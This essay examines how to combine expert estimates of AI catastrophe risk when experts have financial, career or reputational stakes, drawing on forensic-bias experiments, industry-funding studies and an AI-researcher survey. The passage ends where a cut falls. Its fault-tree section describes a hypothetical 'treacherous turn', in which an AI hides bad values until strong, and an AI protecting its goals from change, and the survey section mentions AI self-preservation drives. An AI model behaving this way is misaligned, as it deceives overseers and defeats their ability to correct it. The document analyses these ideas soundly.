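# Combining expert risk estimates when every expert has a stake in the policy

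## What goes wrong when every expert has a stake?

A risk estimate gives how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. Analysts commonly multiply the two, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts as a thousand expected deaths. They can calculate the probability of a house fire from records, by dividing the number of fires by the number of houses and the number of years. An event that has never happened has no such record, so analysts who need a probability have to ask people for one. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviewed 66 sources that put figures on the chance of human extinction and comparable disasters. Of these, 45% relied at least partly on someone's opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument, including every source that discussed artificial intelligence.

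Granger Morgan, of Carnegie Mellon University, defines expert elicitation as seeking carefully reasoned judgements from experts about something uncertain in their own field, often in the form of probabilities. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) divides the work into seven steps: identify the kind of uncertainty, fix the scope, choose the experts, design the questions, prepare the session, hold it and, optionally, combine the answers. Combining them by a formula, such as a mean or a median, is called pooling, and the result is a pooled estimate. Knol and colleagues think of it as a temporary summary of limited knowledge that policymakers can use until the research is done. Morgan warns against using elicitation as a cheap replacement for that research.

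The procedures for AI risk have become fairly elaborate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert studies the risk model alone and writes down a first estimate with reasons. The organisers identify where the experts disagree most, the experts discuss those points together and estimate again, and the organisers pool the second estimates. The protocol also asks for each number in four steps to reduce overconfidence, but people are overconfident whether or not they have a stake in the answer.

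Governments want a single number because they have to make a single decision about whether to pass a rule. To compare the rule's cost with the harm it might prevent, they need an estimate of how probable the harm is. In December 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring expert estimates of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The Secretary of Homeland Security had a year to produce the first report and must send Congress another every ten years.

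A year later Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried a more direct method, opening a closed-door forum on AI "doomsday scenarios" by asking everyone present for their p(doom), the probability they gave to artificial general intelligence proving disastrous for humanity. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reports, based on conversations with people in the room, that the answers varied widely and some participants declined to give one. The senators were considering what guardrails, if any, to put on AI development, and in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) Schumer told them, "Thankfully, we don't have to answer these questions ourselves", since some of the world's leading experts had come to answer them.

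It is hard to find anyone on the guest list who had nothing to gain or lose. The Hill named OpenAI's head of preparedness and a co-founder of Anthropic, two companies that build the systems in question. A preview by Axios (2023) added a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the technology director of the AFL-CIO (the main American federation of trade unions), and Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. Guardrails could cost a laboratory sales or a fund its returns, and they could protect union members' jobs. They could also vindicate a warning or embarrass the person who gave it. Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. On the other side, Omaar (2023), writing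 for a technology-policy think tank, called the claim that AI developers are playing God misleading in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*.

### Stake, bias and conflict of interest

None of that shows that any of the experts gave a biased answer. People often confuse three different things here, and the example of an ordinary garage shows how they differ.

A driver hears a grinding noise and asks a mechanic whether the brakes will last the winter. The mechanic would charge for the repair, so he has a *stake*, meaning something to gain or lose from the driver's decision. Money is the most visible kind of stake, but a career, a reputation, a position taken in public and a moral cause also count. A mechanic who lost a friend to failed brakes has a stake too, though the driver may not know about it.

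The mechanic is *biased* if his errors lean one way, for example if his diagnoses over several hundred cars turn out too gloomy on average. If he is too hopeful about as often and as badly as he is too gloomy, his errors are random, and asking more mechanics like him will help. A stake may cause bias but doesn't prove it. Plenty of mechanics who profit from repairs tell the truth about brakes, and one who works for free might be too gloomy because he only sees broken cars.

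*Conflict of interest* is a term defined by rules. Suppose a town forbids brake inspectors from selling repairs. The rule treats a mechanic's stake as a threat to his judgement, and it applies even if he has never padded a diagnosis. It probably won't cover the man who lost his friend, because his stake isn't financial.

The driver would normally get a second opinion from someone who won't profit from the repair. But if everyone in town who understands brakes sells either repairs or used cars, and the car dealers want this car to look sound, every opinion comes from someone with a stake. The driver can still average the opinions, and the average will be right if the overestimates and underestimates of the risk happen to cancel out. The driver can't tell whether they do, though, and knows too little about brakes to judge whose opinion to discount or by how much.

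### Bostrom, Goertzel and the choice of weights

An early attempt to combine conflicting experts on AI shows how much depends on that discount. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) examines a disagreement between two writers about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across a wide range of domains. Nick Bostrom set out the danger in a 2014 book, and Ben Goertzel answered him in articles in 2015 and 2016. The paper is now of historical interest, and its numbers are meant only for illustration and discussion, but it remains useful because every step is simple enough to redo by hand.

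Baum and colleagues used a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how a system can fail. In their tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together, so its probability is the product of six probabilities. For convenience, they set three of these to 1, the probabilities that superintelligence is possible, that somebody builds a self-improving AI which could become one, and that no other agent deters it. Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed about the other three.

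Bostrom feared a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with the wrong values behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. Goertzel thought that a moderately capable AI would give itself away long before it learned to keep up a deception. Baum and colleagues put the probability that people fail to contain the AI at 0.6 under Bostrom's position and 0.5 under Goertzel's. The two estimates are close because spotting bad values is only one part of containment.

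The gap is wider on whether people will fail to give the AI safe goals. Bostrom held that human values are complicated and that simple, inhuman goals are easier to build in. Goertzel, borrowing from the researcher Kaj Sotala, replied that AI systems were getting good at learning complicated things, and that human values might be harder to learn than most but still learnable. The figures here are 0.9 for Bostrom's view and 0.4 for Goertzel's.

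The remaining probability is that the AI also fails to arrive at safe goals by itself. Bostrom thinks an AI will protect its goals, because a future self with different goals would not carry out the present ones. Goertzel suggested that very intelligent minds might converge on a common set of values, though he didn't insist that humans would like them. Baum and colleagues set the probability of failure at 0.95 for Bostrom's view and 0.5 for Goertzel's.

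Multiplying the figures gives about 0.51 for Bostrom's position (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95) and 0.1 for Goertzel's (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). Baum and colleagues, not the two men, supplied these figures, inferring them from the arguments and trying to be faithful to both.

To combine the two, they gave Bostrom's position on each question a weight between 0 and 1 and gave the remainder to Goertzel's. They say the weights represent their own thinking. They gave Bostrom's view of the treacherous turn only 0.1, partly because the AI of 2017 could learn to recognise faces but was nowhere near outwitting people. That reason may well seem weaker to a reader today. They gave 0.3 to his view of how hard it is to instil human values, and 0.9 to his view that an AI would keep its goals. The probability for each question is the weighted average of the two positions.

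For containment, Goertzel's position contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and Bostrom's contributes 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, for a weighted average of 0.51. The same calculation gives 0.55 for the goals people give the AI and 0.905 for the goals it gives itself. The product of the three averages is about 0.25.

The weights matter, even though equal weights give 0.26, which is close to the paper's result. Baum and colleagues sided with Goertzel on two questions and with Bostrom on the third, and these leanings happened to cancel. The last three rows of the table, which are not in the paper, come from putting other weights into the same formula and leaving all six of the experts' probabilities unchanged.

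| Weight on Bostrom: containment | Weight on Bostrom: goals people give | Weight on Bostrom: goals the AI gives itself | Probability of catastrophe | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | Baum and colleagues |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | Baum and colleagues |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.26 | Baum and colleagues |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 | Baum and colleagues |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.40 | new arithmetic |
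| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | new arithmetic |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.13 | new arithmetic |

Someone who finds Bostrom mostly persuasive would estimate the risk at 0.40, while someone who finds Goertzel persuasive throughout would put it at 0.13. Changing only the judgment about whether an AI would keep its goals lowers the authors' own estimate from 0.25 to 0.15. Whoever sets the weights can get any answer from 0.1 to 0.51, so the choice of weights can change the result as much as swapping one expert for the other. That person also decides at which stage to combine the estimates. Averaging the two final answers instead of the components gives about 0.31.

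Baum and colleagues acknowledged that 0.25 was a poor estimate. They had no justification for setting three of the probabilities to 1, and they particularly doubted that someone was certain to build a self-improving AI. For that reason alone, 0.25 was probably too high, and errors in the other figures could make it too high by several orders of magnitude. Both experts might also be wrong, in which case the true figure could be almost anything.

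Bostrom and Goertzel also disagreed about policy. Bostrom had proposed a single international project whose scientists would work in physical isolation. Goertzel had criticised that plan in print and argued for open development, in which the AI would learn from contact with many people. Strong confinement makes an escape less likely, but it may also deprive the AI of chances to learn human values. The best level of confinement therefore depends on the probabilities in dispute. Both men had a stake in the policy because they had taken public positions on it before anyone turned their arguments into numbers. This doesn't mean that either was wrong about the risk.

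### Who weighs, and who picks the weigher

A decision-maker who wants a single estimate faces two problems. The people who know enough to give one also have a stake in the policy, and there is no agreed *integrator*, a person or team that weighs the conflicting estimates and answers for the combined result. The obvious candidate for this role is a *neutral expert*, someone unbiased on the question and informed enough to judge the arguments about it. Baum and colleagues seem to have such a person in mind when they write that "A neutral observer should consider arguments and estimates from all available experts".

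Expertise and independence are hard to find in the same person. Choosing between estimates of 0.1 and 0.9 for the treacherous turn requires understanding the argument well, and people mostly gain that understanding by working in the field, where their salaries, colleagues and published opinions give them a stake. Suitable experts are scarce even before anyone screens for stakes. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that meaningful estimates need experts who combine deep knowledge of a risk domain with enough understanding of AI development, and that such people are even rarer than domain experts in general.

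A formula for combining expert estimates needs weights, and somebody has to choose them. The method in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) starts from the policymaker's own prior confidence that each expert is right, say 0.6 for one and 0.7 for another. Equal weights also express a judgement that everyone on the list deserves the same belief, and somebody drew up the list. In *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007), the analyst identifies the experts and writes the scheme for combining their answers. Under many Bayesian schemes, which start from a prior belief and revise it as the experts report, the analyst becomes a "meta expert" and supplies the prior as well.

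If a government appoints an integrator, whoever makes the appointment may also have a stake in the policy. The senators who convened the 2023 forum had policy aims of their own. One of them, Mike Rounds, told Axios that the group had "five or six" bills in view, and Schumer left that afternoon's session on national security calling for robust investment in defence AI. An appointer who wants a low number can get one without tampering with any estimate, by choosing, from several honest and competent candidates, the one who finds Goertzel's side more convincing. If a committee makes the choice instead, the same problem arises with whoever appoints the committee, and nothing in the logic of the problem ends this regress.

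The paper by Baum and colleagues is itself a test case. Its authors belonged to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and the Future of Life Institute, which is also concerned with existential risk, funded the work with a grant. A sceptic might expect such authors to lean towards alarm. Another sceptic might suspect a lean towards Goertzel, because he commented on a draft and Bostrom is not among the people they thank. They sided with Goertzel on two questions out of three and still reported a one-in-four chance of catastrophe, so either sceptic could take the result as confirmation. To settle the matter, someone would have to judge whether 0.1 was a fair weight for the treacherous turn. That person would need the same knowledge as the authors and would probably have acquired it in the same sort of place.

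A legislature can end the regress by naming an official, as Congress did with the Secretary of Homeland Security. That settles who signs the report, but the department passed the assessment itself to a research centre run for it by RAND, a policy research organisation. In the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reported that an asteroid about three kilometres across strikes roughly once in ten million years and that a supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000. They gave no probability for AI, calling the likelihood of catastrophe "deeply uncertain". They doubted that structured elicitation would help much with a risk so new, because there was little evidence. That reason would hold even if every expert were disinterested.

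## Do stakes change experts' estimates, and has this been shown for AI risk?

Suppose a researcher at an AI company puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and a researcher at a safety charity puts it at 20%. Each estimate suits the researcher's interests. An expert's estimate can come to match their stake in at least four ways, and in some of them the stake hasn't changed the expert's mind.

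The company researcher may believe 10% but say 1% because her employer would hate to see the higher number published, which is *deliberate misreporting*. Or she may sincerely believe 1% because she reads reassuring papers generously and searches alarming ones for mistakes. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, and people often don't notice they are doing it.

She may also have thought 1% as a student and taken the job for that reason, while classmates who thought 20% went to the charity. This is *self-selection*. In *selection by funders or employers*, a company interviews people with all sorts of views and hires the relaxed ones, or a foundation funds the worried ones. Neither kind of selection changes anyone's judgement, but a panel from the company will still give lower estimates than a panel from the charity.

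| Route | What the stake does to belief | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misreporting | Nothing; only the stated figure moves | Private answers differ from public ones, or the gap shrinks when accuracy pays |
| Motivated reasoning | Belief moves once the stake arrives | People who get a side by chance come to favour it, even in private and with a reward for accuracy |
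| Self-selection | Nothing; the belief came first | Views before a career choice predict which side people join |
| Selection by funders or employers | Nothing; the belief came first | Successful applicants hold different views from equally able applicants who failed |

Nearly all the good measurements of how stakes affect estimates come from outside AI. The most useful come from studies that assign people to sides at random, so that prior agreement doesn't determine who ends up on which side. Any gap that then appears between the sides' estimates must come from the side people were assigned.

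### Forensic experts and the side that hires them

Courts are a convenient place to study whether stakes change experts' estimates, because opposing lawyers hire experts to assess the same person. Chevalier and colleagues surveyed 109 evaluators and found that those who usually worked for the defence preferred ways of reporting a risk score that made the offender look as safe as possible (Palo Alto University, *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*). But lawyers look for experts who will agree with them, and experts can turn lawyers down, so a survey like this can't show whether working for the defence changed evaluators' preferences or whether evaluators who already had those preferences ended up working for the defence.

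Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, used deception to get round the problem. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard instruments for judging how dangerous a sex offender is. In return, the experts agreed to come back a few weeks later and score some files for pay. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 108 returned. Each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, he made slightly slanted remarks, as a real lawyer might, and hinted at more paid work. The experts then scored the same files, at $100 each.

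One of the instruments, the PCL-R, is a checklist of psychopathic traits on which a score of 30 or more is considered dangerous. On the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. Murrie and colleagues also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if they were opposing each other at trial. The prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of these pairs, whereas ordinary scoring error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The largest gap between the groups' averages was 0.85 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call a large effect. The gap was smaller on the other instrument, the Static-99, which requires less judgement from the scorer.

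So the side an expert works for can by itself shift the expert's estimate, even within weeks of formal training in how to make it. It is less clear whether the experts knew they were doing this. An expert hoping for more work could have skewed the scores on purpose. But when Murrie asked afterwards who was most vulnerable to this bias, the experts named people unlike themselves. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. They seem to have believed their own scores, although anyone who had cheated probably wouldn't have admitted it. Murrie also said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that some of the experts showed no bias in their scoring.

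Experts also sort themselves through the work they accept. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 forensic psychologists in jurisdictions with the death penalty whose capital cases they would accept, and measured their support for the penalty on a nine-point scale. The 140 who would work for anyone averaged 3.33, while the 18 who would work for the defence but not the prosecution averaged 2.04. Neal had expected some to work for the prosecution but not the defence, but found none. The 42 who would refuse all capital cases averaged 2.69, so those willing to take them support the death penalty slightly more than the profession as a whole. The survey measured attitudes and stated willingness, so it can't show that any of these psychologists would score a defendant differently.

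Later experiments have had less clear results than Murrie's. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child-abuse case and told them that the defence, the victim's side or the court had retained them. The three groups rated the child's statement as about equally credible, but the defence's experts put more emphasis on evidence that undermined it. Half of the participants had used a structured method from intelligence work, a grid that compares each piece of evidence with several rival explanations, and it made no detectable difference. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier experiment in which letters from opposing sides produced no bias. Their own participants worked online for a voucher worth a few euros, a much smaller stake than a career, but it would still be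 rash to assume that every stake moves every estimate by as much as Murrie found.

### Bias in people who are trying to be accurate

Bargaining experiments do more to separate lying from sincere error, because they reward people for accurate guesses. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used a real dispute in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers gave 98 business students the same 27 pages of evidence and randomly assigned half to be plaintiffs and half to be defendants. Before negotiating, the students guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, and a close guess earned them money or credit towards a grade. The judge had awarded $30,560. The plaintiffs' guesses exceeded the defendants' by $21,783 on average, about 70% of the award.

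Students who exaggerated on purpose would have lost the reward, so these guesses were probably sincere, though the reward may have been too small to settle the matter. But an earlier version of the experiment, described by Autor (2006) in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, also varied when participants learned their role. Some learned it before they read the evidence, and others learned it only after they had read the evidence and made their guess. The idea was that it is easier to read evidence in a slanted way than to revise an honest estimate after making it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), reviewing this line of work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information, which is roughly what psychologists call motivated reasoning.

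Babcock and colleagues reduced the bias by asking half of the students to write down the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. For those students the gap fell to $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size, and 96% of pairs settled, compared with 65% in the untreated group. Telling people about the bias had no effect in the researchers' earlier work. Participants expected their opponent to be biased but thought they themselves were immune, as the forensic experts later did.

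Assigning people a side can shift their predictions even when they have no money at stake. In a classroom exercise, Spamann (2020, *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*) assigned 391 law students to argue one side of a Supreme Court case on insider trading or to act as the judge. Most had the role for 40 minutes or less. In an anonymous survey afterwards, over half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. The mock judges fell in between. In two of the semesters, Spamann reminded a random half of the class that they were no longer advocates and should answer as a "neutral, sober observer", but the reminder had no detectable effect.

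Spamann also explains how to detect bias in estimates when nobody knows the true probability, which matters a great deal for AI. There is only one true probability, so if two groups that differ only by a coin toss give systematically different answers, at least one group must be wrong. The method can't identify the wrong group or rule out that both are wrong. For example, both could be too pessimistic about the government's chances, one less so than the other. Still, a researcher could use it to detect the effect of a stake on estimates of AI catastrophe without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens.

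### Tobacco and drug companies

The experiments involve small stakes and last an hour or a day. Research on industry funding covers larger stakes, but nobody assigned the funding at random.

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews of the evidence on passive smoking from 1980 to 1995. Two assessors rated the reviews' quality without knowing the hypothesis or who had written each review. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking was harmless, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of them. When Barnes and Bero analysed industry ties together with quality, peer review, topic and year, only industry ties were associated with a review's conclusion. The odds that an affiliated author would call passive smoking harmless were 88 times the odds for other authors. That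 estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval of 16 to 477, but even the low end is a large difference.

These authors reviewed a literature that was open to everyone, much as an AI expert does when forming an estimate. But the comparison doesn't separate the four routes. Industry money may have changed what the authors thought, or the industry may have found the few scientists who already doubted the harm. Internal industry documents from the same dispute show that companies chose investigators carefully. They wanted Japanese investigators to run a study in Japan because they thought nothing else would be a credible answer to a Japanese researcher who had reported harm.

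The effect is much smaller in drug and device research. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues pooled papers that compared company-sponsored studies with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 non-sponsored studies reported that the product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies did.

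Careless methods don't seem to explain the gap, since the sponsored studies did as well as the others on the standard checks and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets the treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often, which looks like biased judgement in the sponsor's favour. Part of the gap may also be innocent, because a company may pay only for trials it expects to succeed. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate quality for efficacy results and low quality for conclusions. Drug advisory committees are a closer match than trials for experts estimating a risk, because committee members vote on evidence that other people produced.

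Together, the experiments make it hard to argue that expertise protects people from bias toward their own side, and the funding studies suggest that the effect can range from modest to overwhelming. Neither set of studies gives a figure that could be applied to AI.

### Who has what at stake over AI

Company staff have the most visible stake. AI companies pay partly in shares, and in October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion worth at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. A law that delayed new models could reduce the value of the shares employees still hold, which gives them a reason to estimate the risk as low. They can also have a financial reason to estimate it as high. A warning that a product might end civilisation also advertises how powerful it is, and a strict licensing rule may hurt small rivals more than the large company that asked for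 it.

The companies disagree about the rules they want. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group campaigning for stronger safeguards. An employee's financial interest as a shareholder, the employer's politics and the employee's own views may therefore conflict.

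Safety researchers have less money at stake but perhaps as much to lose. In early 2025, the foundation Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research. An applicant who had come to think the risk negligible would have struggled to justify a grant, and for someone living on a one-year grant, the next one is the whole of next year's income. Their friends may work in the field too. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 42% of the specialists had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the gravest risks, compared with 9% of the generalist forecasters.

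Academics can look neutral by comparison, since many of them have neither shares nor safety grants, but they do have professional standing to protect. A professor who has spent twenty years on one approach to AI has a reason to doubt that a rival approach will soon outthink everyone, and one whose warnings brought fame has a reason to keep warning. Public positions are the hardest stake to quantify. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, would badly damage their reputations by announcing that they now put the risk at 2%. So would anyone who has told a legislature that the danger is science fiction and then changes the estimate to 20%.

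One objection is that everyone also has a stake in staying alive, so even an employee who owns shares and sincerely believes the risk is 20% ought to want it known. This may deter people who think the danger is high from lying outright. It probably does less to prevent motivated reasoning, because one person's estimate barely changes the chance of a catastrophe but may well determine whether that person keeps their job.

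### What Field's survey found

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports some of the most relevant data. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but also about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in the ERA:AI Fellowship, an AI safety programme in Cambridge. About one in ten (111 people) responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship, which also paid for the survey.

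Field asked people how strongly they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average answers to four of them, where AGI means an AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
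| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry didn't answer very differently from academics, which suggests that pay wasn't driving the answers. They were slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated, but the gap was only 0.3 points and there were fewer than 20 of them, so it could easily be chance. They were also the least likely of the three groups to call safety work a waste of time. However, "industry" covers engineers and researchers at any sort of firm, and many of them may own no shares in a company that builds frontier models.

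The safety researchers do worry about AI more than other researchers. But they made up only 9.3% of respondents, or about ten people, and their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, as they would be if only seven of them had rated the statements. Their greater worry is unsurprising, since most of them came through a single fellowship that selects people for their interest in AI safety. Their work might have made them more worried, but they may well have been worried before they started it.

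Field was mainly interested in knowledge, and the survey asked how well people knew four terms from the safety literature. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew that term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, which when squared means that familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Some contrasts look starker, such as the one for "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of AI systems as they outgrow human abilities. Among people who knew that term, 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

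### Does knowledge raise concern, or concern bring knowledge?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its arguments. If so, a decision-maker should give more weight to the people who know the literature, who are also the more worried ones. But the same correlation between familiarity and worry would appear if people who were already worried had read the literature and people who thought the subject silly had not. Taking a job in safety could also produce both, since people in those jobs learn the field's vocabulary and have worried colleagues.

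The survey includes one experiment on whether knowledge raises concern. Field randomly assigned each respondent a short passage to read, either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge raises concern, because the passages took less than five minutes to read, which is too little time to learn a field, and only 87 people got that far in the survey.

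Another result suggests that vocabulary is a poor measure of understanding. Although 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation, which is a large part of what the term refers to, so people can evidently hold the idea without knowing the term. Knowing the term "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, may be a better indication of which websites a person reads than of how well they can judge the risk.

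The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could also turn Field's argument round and suggest that alarm may come from not knowing how the systems work. That inference is no better than Field's, because each camp knows its own literature best, as we would expect whichever camp is right.

Much larger surveys can at least show whether people outside the safety community are also concerned. The largest that Field cites is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in 2024 by Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group. Field reports that roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Safety researchers are a small minority of the people who publish at the big conferences, so it would be hard to explain that figure by safety grants alone. It might still be too high if worried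 people were more likely to reply, a problem Field also warns of in the smaller survey. Conference authors also have stakes of their own, most obviously in the field's continued growth.

### What a decisive study would need

No study appears to have compared AI experts' risk estimates with measurements of their stakes. Field recorded participants' line of work but told them that the survey would collect no personal information, which rules out data on shares, salaries and grants. Field also asked for agreement with statements rather than probabilities. The results for the forensic experts and the law students make it plausible that stakes bias estimates of AI risk, but nobody has shown whether they do.

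To settle whether stakes change experts' estimates of AI risk, a study would have to measure each expert's stakes directly, because job titles are too crude a measure. It would record the value of their shares, the portion of their income that depends on safety grants, and the positions they have taken in public. It would ask for the probability of a clearly defined event by a given date, once in confidence and once for publication, since a difference between the two answers would expose misreporting. It could also ask questions that resolve within about a year and pay for accurate answers to those.

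The harder part is finding stakes that people didn't choose. No company will give out shares by lottery for a study. But a foundation with more good applicants than money could draw lots among the borderline ones, and a researcher could compare the estimates of winners and losers a year later. Takeovers and sudden lay-offs also change what people stand to gain, for reasons mostly unrelated to their views on extinction. To measure whether people's views affect who enters and stays in the field, researchers would have to question students before they chose a career and applicants before they were accepted or rejected, then follow them for several years, including those who left the field.

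It would also need far more people than Field had. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16/*d*² members for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.85, the largest Murrie and colleagues found, would take about 22 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.2, which could still matter to a policy, would take 400 per group, and it might be hard to find that many safety researchers willing to disclose their finances.

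In the meantime, a researcher could run a cheaper study by repeating Spamann's exercise at an AI conference. Participants would be randomly assigned to argue for or against a rule on advanced AI, then asked in private for the probability of a catastrophe. This would test whether people who know a lot about AI are any harder to sway than law students given a 40-minute assignment. It wouldn't measure how many percentage points owning shares shifts an expert's risk estimate.

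## Does combining many estimates remove the bias?

Nobody can say how far a given expert's stake has moved their estimate, so a decision-maker can't correct the estimates one at a time. Combining many estimates might help, since one person's error may offset another's. In the standard example, about 800 people at a fair in rural England guessed the weight of an ox. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. The typical individual guess was much further off, as Dietrich and List (2026) recount in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*.

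Presumably few of the people guessing the ox's weight cared whether it was heavy or light. If most of them had been trying to sell it, the middle guess would probably have been too high, and asking 8,000 sellers instead of 800 would not have corrected the error.

### Three formulas, three answers

Suppose five experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The *arithmetic mean* is the sum divided by five, or 23%. The *median* is the middle estimate, 5%.

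To find the *mean of log-odds*, the analyst converts each probability *p* into ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), which gives −6.91, −4.60, −2.94, −1.39 and 2.20. These average −2.73, and converting that back to a probability with 1/(1 + e^2.73) gives about 6%.

The formulas differ in which experts affect the result most. In the arithmetic mean, the 90% expert contributes 18 of the 23 percentage points, and the experts at the low end can hardly affect the result because 1% is already so close to zero. Log-odds have no lower limit, so an expert who moves from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand pulls the result down a long way. The table shows what happens when one estimate changes or one expert replaces another.

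| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Mean of log-odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 90% | 23% | 6% | 5% |
| Lowest expert says 0.001% instead | 23% | 2.5% | 5% |
| An expert who says 50% replaces the one who said 1% | 33% | 14% | 20% |
| An expert who says 0.5% replaces the one who said 20% | 19% | 3% | 1% |

The reasons to prefer one formula to another depend on what the decision-maker believes about the experts. If exactly one of the five is right and each is equally likely to be, the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. If all five are measuring the same thing with errors that multiply the odds up or down, averaging the log-odds makes more sense. Dietrich and List point out that when the choice of scale is arbitrary, an average has meaning only relative to that scale, whereas the median requires only that the estimates can be put in order. The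 median is also the only value that no majority considers too high or too low.

An analyst who has already seen the estimates could pick whichever formula gives the answer they like. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends fixing the formula before the elicitation, which prevents this and also stops others from suspecting it.

Fixing the formula for combining estimates does not stop an organiser from biasing the result through the choice of experts. Every expert in the last two rows of the table reports honestly, but the median moves from 5% to 20% in one row and to 1% in the other. An organiser who can replace a single expert on this panel can put the median anywhere between 1% and 20%.

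The median limits the influence of any one extreme expert, but when a panel has two camps, it is especially sensitive to the number of people in each. This can give whoever chooses the panel a great deal of influence over the result. Suppose five company researchers say 1% and four safety researchers say 20%. The median is 1%. If the organiser invites two more safety researchers who also say 20%, the median jumps to 20%, while the mean of log-odds rises only from 4% to 5.5%.

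### How much a bigger panel helps

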